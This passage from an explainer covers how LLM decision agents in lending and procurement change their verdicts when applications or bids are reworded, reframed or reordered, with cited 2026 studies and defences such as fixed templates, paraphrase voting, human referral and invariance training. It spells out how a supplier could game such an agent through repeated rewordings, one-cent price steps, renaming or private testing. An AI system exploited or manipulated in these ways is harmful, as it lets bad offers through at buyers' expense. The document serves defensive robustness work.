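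| More formal tone | Sometimes | Applicant |
| Stress on different values or consequences | Doubtful | Applicant |
| Emotional story | No, it adds content | Applicant |
| Weaker second application | No, it adds an option | Applicant |

Paraphrasing is the closest to a repeated lottery, because an applicant can always write another version. The 18 percent flip rate comes from small models and difficult dilemmas, so it does not predict whether a second loan application would succeed. It does show that, when no rule settles the case, a model can be unstable enough for someone to get the answer they want by trying new wordings blindly.

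Correcting the grammar is different because an applicant can do it only once. Its effect is systematic, so a well-advised applicant would do it before first applying and have nothing more to gain from it after a refusal. Reframing also shifts decisions in a predictable direction, and an applicant who has been refused knows which way to push. FRAGILE used the same kind of knowledge to aim each frame against the model's first choice. An applicant can combine reframing with rewording by writing several versions of a favourable frame.

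When an explicit rule decides the case, an applicant gains little by rewording the application but could gain a lot by misstating the relevant fact. In the mortgage case, changing the credit score from 672 to 700 should turn a refusal into an approval. Chun and Elkins found that, across all their cases, the models responded correctly to such changes 82 percent of the time. A lender that relies on such a rule therefore needs to get the credit score from an independent source, not from the application.

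## How to make a decision depend less on wording

A lender can get credit scores from a credit bureau instead of relying on what applicants write about their credit. A valve buyer can go further and keep the agent from seeing the supplier's wording at all. This is usually the first measure to try, because it doesn't require changing the model. Other options are to make the agent's decisions steadier, limit what a supplier gains by trying again, or retrain the model.

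### Reduce the offer to fixed fields

The buyer can ask suppliers to enter the unit price, quantity, delivery date and warranty in separate fields of a form. Software then copies the entries into the buyer's own template, and the agent reads only the completed template. Offers with the same terms become the same text, so a supplier gains nothing from reordering clauses or adding a table. If the decision depends only on price, an ordinary program can apply the price limit without a language model.

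The template's surface form can matter too, as the loan formats tested by Azime and colleagues show, but the supplier can't change it. The buyer may struggle to find the safest template by following a rule of style. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) classified 50 prompts for LLM judges by six features, including length, sentence structure and the layout of the criteria. None of the features explained how well different models agreed better than a random grouping of the prompts did.

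A form with only fixed fields leaves out any term that has no field. An "other remarks" field lets the supplier add such terms, but the decision can then depend on the supplier's wording again.

Buyers who want to keep accepting letters can have a language model extract the fields, but the extraction is then sensitive to wording. One letter might quote "$46 per valve including handling" and another "$39.50 per valve, plus $6.50 per valve for handling". The total price is the same, but a model that takes the first figure it finds would record the second offer as below the $40 market price.

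*LLM StructCore* (2026) tested this kind of two-step design on clinical notes. A language model condensed each note, and fixed code turned the result into a completed form. The best submitted version scored 0.63 out of 1 on F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong entries. Any given note left out most of the items on the form, so prices in a bid should be easier to extract. Fixed code gives the same result whenever it receives the same fields, but those fields may be wrong.

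*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) compared three wordings of an extraction prompt on hospital discharge summaries and examined which fields stayed stable. A buyer that extracts fields from a supplier's letter should also check each field separately, but by varying the wording of the letter instead of the prompt. It can then send the extracted fields back to the supplier and make them the terms of the contract. If the price was recorded as $39.50, the supplier would have to honour that price or correct it.

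### Put competing offers in a standard order, or average over orders

The order of bids can also sway an agent that compares them, so the buyer should sort them by something that suppliers cannot easily change. Alphabetical order would let a company gain an advantage by renaming itself, for example to AAA Valves. A new random order for each request is fair on average, but a supplier could resubmit its bid to get another chance at a favorable position.

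Putting the bids in a standard order makes the result repeatable but leaves the position bias in place. In the mock shop, telling the agent to ignore position also left most of the bias. Averaging over different orders works better. With two bids, the agent can judge them in both orders and the buyer can average the log-odds, which cancels any fixed advantage of coming first. Ten bids have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the buyer can try only a sample.

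Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured how much such a sample helps. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter decision model of the same type as Jev and compared its average accuracy with the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested. The gap between the two shows how much accuracy depends on order.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap, in points | Text processed, relative to one order |
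|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1× |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2× |
| Average over 4 | 68.5% | 5.0 | 4× |
| Average over 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8× |
| Shortlist, then average over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |

Averaging over eight orders worked almost perfectly with four options, leaving a gap of 0.1 points on one dataset, but with 60 options the gap was 2.8 points. A buyer with many bids should therefore first remove the clearly unsuitable ones by scoring each bid separately.

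With tree attention, the model processes each option using the question but not the other options, and all options start from the same position number. The model therefore computes the same result for an option wherever it appears in the list. This takes the least computation of the complete solutions in the table, but customers of a commercial service usually cannot change how the model processes its input.

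Subtracting an estimate of the model's average preference for each position widened the gap to 12.5 points. Liu and colleagues infer that most of the order effect varied from question to question. None of these methods deals with the wording of the bids.

### Decide on several rewordings and take the majority

If the agent accepts 16 percent of the variants of an overpriced offer, which corresponds to a decision margin of −1 and wording noise of 1, a supplier that tries 20 independent variants has a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance.

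Now suppose the buyer's software writes five independent rewordings of each submission and follows the majority of the agent's decisions. With q = 0.16, the chance that at least three of the five are acceptances is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ = 3.2%

With the vote, a single submission has only a 3.2 percent chance of succeeding. But if each submission gets five new rewordings, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is still 1 − 0.968²⁰, or 48 percent. If the provider reveals log-odds, averaging them works better than voting because the average also reflects how close each decision was. Averaging lowers the chance of success to 1.3 percent for one submission and about 23 percent for 20.

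These figures depend on the five rewordings being independent. If the software keeps the supplier's headings and clause order, all five will share their effect. If half of the wording variance is shared in this way, averaging the log-odds leaves a 10 percent chance of acceptance on one try and 87 percent over 20 tries.

The buyer can avoid this by extracting the terms and putting them into five fixed templates of its own. A deterministic agent would then receive the same five texts whenever the supplier resubmitted the same terms, and would give the same answers.

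Asking the agent five times about one wording is easier but does not have the same effect. To see why, add sampling noise ε, with variance σ², to the margin model, so that the log-odds behind one answer are m + e + ε. The average of K answers to one wording has an expected squared distance from m of

e² + σ²/K

More answers shrink only the second term. With K different wordings, the distance becomes

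((e₁ + … + e_K)/K)² + σ²/K

so the wording effects can cancel, provided they do not all push the same way. This is a simplified version of a derivation by Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*.

Repeated sampling can increase the difference between two wordings. If the valve buyer takes the majority of 101 samples at temperature 1, the letter's chance of acceptance falls from 46 to about 21 percent, while the table's rises from 52 to about 66 percent. With more samples, the results approach those of greedy decoding.

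Combining several rewordings doesn't always cancel the errors they cause. In experiments with a robot-control model that had learned each task from a single instruction, the robot succeeded in 86 percent of trials with that instruction and 48 percent with a paraphrase. Generating an action from each of three paraphrases and choosing the action closest to the others raised success only to 53 percent, because the paraphrases shared a bias. Few language models have seen only one wording of a task, but a purchasing agent trained on one standard form could have a similar weakness.

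A steadier decision can also be consistently wrong. Faghih and colleagues found that majority votes over paraphrases corrected some wrong answers but overturned some correct ones. If an agent would accept a bad offer in 60 percent of paraphrases of the offer, taking a majority vote over five paraphrases raises the chance of acceptance to 68 percent.

The buyer can also combine votes from different models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an odd-sized group gives the same verdict on every variant if more than half of its members do so individually and agree with one another. The proof doesn't show how to find such models, but groups of judging models were more robust in the paper's experiments.

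Voting also takes longer. In the robot experiments by Li and colleagues, processing four instructions took about three times as long as processing one, even when they were batched.

### Refer disagreements to a person

The buyer can use the five decisions to find close calls. If they split three to two, a person decides. Otherwise, the agent follows the majority. Under a stricter rule, a person decides whenever the five decisions are not unanimous.

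The table compares the measures for the offer with a 16 percent acceptance rate. It assumes that the reviewer always refuses the offer and that the supplier can then resubmit it unless the buyer has stored the decision.

| Procedure | Accepted on one try | Accepted within 20 tries | Referred on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 16% | 97% | 0% |
| Majority of five | 3.2% | 48% | 0% |
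| Majority, with 3–2 splits referred | 0.3% | 6% | 18% |
| Unanimous, with all other cases referred | 0.01% | 0.2% | 58% |
| First majority decision stored | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0% |

Whether referral is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong acceptance costs. If it costs $60,000, referring the 3–2 splits saves about $1,700 per offer of this kind on the first try, and the buyer would break even at about $9,600 per review. For a $50 refund, the break-even price is about $8. These limits would be lower in practice, because the buyer would also pay to review some good offers.

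Referring a case to a reviewer when the variants produce different answers won't catch a mistake the agent makes on every variant. Presentation may also sway the reviewer, so it helps to show them the extracted terms before the supplier's letter.

### Store the decision under the offer's terms

If the software stores each decision, it can answer a resubmission without consulting the agent. It extracts the terms, looks them up in a database, and returns the earlier answer if it finds a match. In the example, storing the first majority decision keeps the chance of acceptance at 3.2 percent however many times the supplier rewords the letter. Storing a single decision without a vote would keep it at 16 percent.

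An exact match is easy to evade. The supplier can offer the valves at $46.00, then $45.99, and so on down to $45.81. Each price counts as a new offer, so the supplier gets 20 draws and has its 48 percent chance again. For 10,000 valves, the last offer is only $1,900 cheaper than the first and still costs the manufacturer $58,100 too much.

The buyer can prevent this by applying each refusal to all later offers that are no better on any term, and by requiring a minimum improvement before the agent reconsiders. If the agent refuses $46 and the minimum reduction is $1, the supplier has to offer $45 or less to get another decision. The minimum should be measured from the refused price, because with fixed price bands a one-cent change could still move an offer into a new band. Contracts with many terms are harder to compare, since a supplier can trade a slightly longer warranty for a slightly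 later delivery.

A supplier can also evade the match by rewording its letter. If the software then extracts a different warranty period, the database will treat the same terms as a new offer. Submitting through a second company has the same effect if the buyer stores decisions by supplier.

Storing decisions does not protect the buyer against a supplier who tests wordings privately, because the supplier's first submission will already use a wording that works, and the buyer will store an acceptance. The buyer can prevent this, apart from errors in extraction, by extracting the facts from the submission and putting them into its own templates, so that the supplier's wording never reaches the agent.

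Storing decisions also makes mistakes last longer. If the agent accepts a good offer in 84 percent of variants, the offer still has a 3.2 percent chance of losing the majority vote, and an honest supplier would then keep receiving the same refusal. The buyer therefore needs to set an expiry date for stored decisions and give suppliers a way to ask a person to reconsider. A new model or a change in market prices should also trigger a fresh decision.

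### Limit or charge for resubmissions

A limit on attempts is simple to enforce and reduces the supplier's chances even if the buyer cannot match terms reliably. With three tries, the supplier in the example succeeds 41 percent of the time if a single decision settles each try, and 9 percent of the time if a majority of five does.

A fee for each try deters repeated attempts only if it exceeds what another try is worth. With the majority vote in place, each try at the valve contract is worth about $1,900 to the supplier, so a $20 fee would hardly deter it. A try at a $50 refund is worth only $1.60, so any fee above that would make repeated claims unprofitable.

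Both measures also affect people who resubmit to correct a mistake. The buyer could allow one free correction or return the fee when the terms have materially improved. Neither measure affects private tests.

### Train the model for invariance

The measures so far leave the model unchanged. A buyer that can retrain its model could instead teach it to give the same answer to different wordings of the same question. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should make this consistency an explicit goal of training.

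*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared several ways to make a model's decisions depend less on wording. The thesis starts from the problem that different wordings of the same example can produce conflicting changes to the model during training. For each wording, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the proposed change to every parameter. For 57 percent of the parameters in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two wordings produced gradients in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients made the overall change about 20 percent smaller than the changes for the individual wordings.

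Sadrieh's first method, Prompt-TIES, replaces the plain average with three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20 percent of the proposed changes to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with the same sign as the total.

Suppose that, after the first step, the proposed changes to one parameter from four wordings are +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. Their plain average is +0.05. Their total is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the two positive changes and changes the parameter by +0.45. The second method, Prompt-DARE, drops 20 percent of the changes at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

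Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, using human-written prompt templates, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct answer. The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of an example's scores across templates, averaged over the examples that the model could solve with at least one template. The table gives this variance first and the average score second.

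| Model | Ordinary training on several wordings | Prompt-TIES | Prompt-DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.114 / 0.522 | 0.067 / 0.500 | 0.063 / 0.481 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.124 / 0.548 | 0.056 / 0.541 | 0.056 / 0.540 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.031 / 0.658 | 0.026 / 0.643 | 0.029 / 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.033 / 0.599 | 0.034 / 0.550 | 0.033 / 0.546 |

The new methods roughly halved the variance in the two small models, with a modest loss of accuracy. They did little for the larger models, which were already much more stable. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a technique that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The thesis used LoRA only for the larger models, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of size.

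A more serious doubt for a buyer is that Prompt-TIES helped much less when the software scored a model by picking the listed answer with the highest probability. The variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 in the small Llama model and from 0.064 to 0.063 in the small Qwen model. Sadrieh argues that this scoring hides instability in the text that models write. But a purchasing agent that only chooses between "accept" and "reject" does something close to picking a listed answer, so it may benefit much less than the main results suggest.

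The thesis also tested PPCL, a method that penalises a model for giving different probabilities to the same answer under different wordings. It gave the lowest variance of any method on Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one template. The Llama models became more consistent on familiar tasks and templates, but not on new ones.

Training on several templates worked well when the test used the same tasks and templates. In Llama3.1-8B, it reduced the variance on new examples from about 0.026, with one training template, to 0.0065. A buyer should train on its own kind of offer, in as many realistic wordings as it can collect. Choosing a single best template is a poor substitute, because the best template often depended on the example.

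Other studies also found gains from training on several wordings:

- Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models without an answer key, using the majority answer across several prompt formats as the target. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average flip rate fell from about 33 to 21 percent. Agreement also improved on formats withheld from training, but the researchers did not test edits designed to mislead the model.
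- *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrases made small models as consistent as much larger ones.
- Training the robot on paraphrases changed the effect of a new wording from a loss of 38 percentage points to a gain of 2. Equal training on the original instructions still left a loss of 32 points.

The majority answer is a risky training target when the model is often wrong, because training could teach the agent to accept a bad offer in every wording. Hejabi and colleagues found a strict majority for 94 percent of examples, but those majority answers had an average F1 score of only 59.5 out of 100. A buyer that can afford decisions checked by people should train on those instead.

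### Check the result with fresh variants

A buyer can test whether a measure worked by running the same new variants through the old and new systems. The variants should come from writers and models that had no part in training the agent or choosing its templates, and should describe offers the agent has not seen. A person needs to check that the variants keep the original meaning. In the robot study, one researcher judged that 32 percent of the paraphrases changed the task, although an automatic check had passed all of them.

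One new variant per offer is too few. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) rewrote each of its questions once and found no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 of them, but this result covers only those rewrites. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the number of distinct answers was still rising at the fifth and last paraphrase tested. The buyer should report the flip rate alongside average accuracy, as *Maya a1* does.

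The buyer should also count wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. They should check that the decision still changes when a real term changes, such as the price falling from $46 to $38. Li and colleagues did a similar check on their retrained robot by giving it the instruction for a different task, to make sure it had not learned to ignore instructions.

Detecting rare failures requires a large test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system accepts a bad offer in fewer than 1 percent of submissions, the buyer needs about 300 independent submissions with no acceptances. The test should cover the complete system, including extraction, templates and stored decisions. It should also include repeated submissions with one-cent changes and a guided search by someone trying to get a bad offer accepted.
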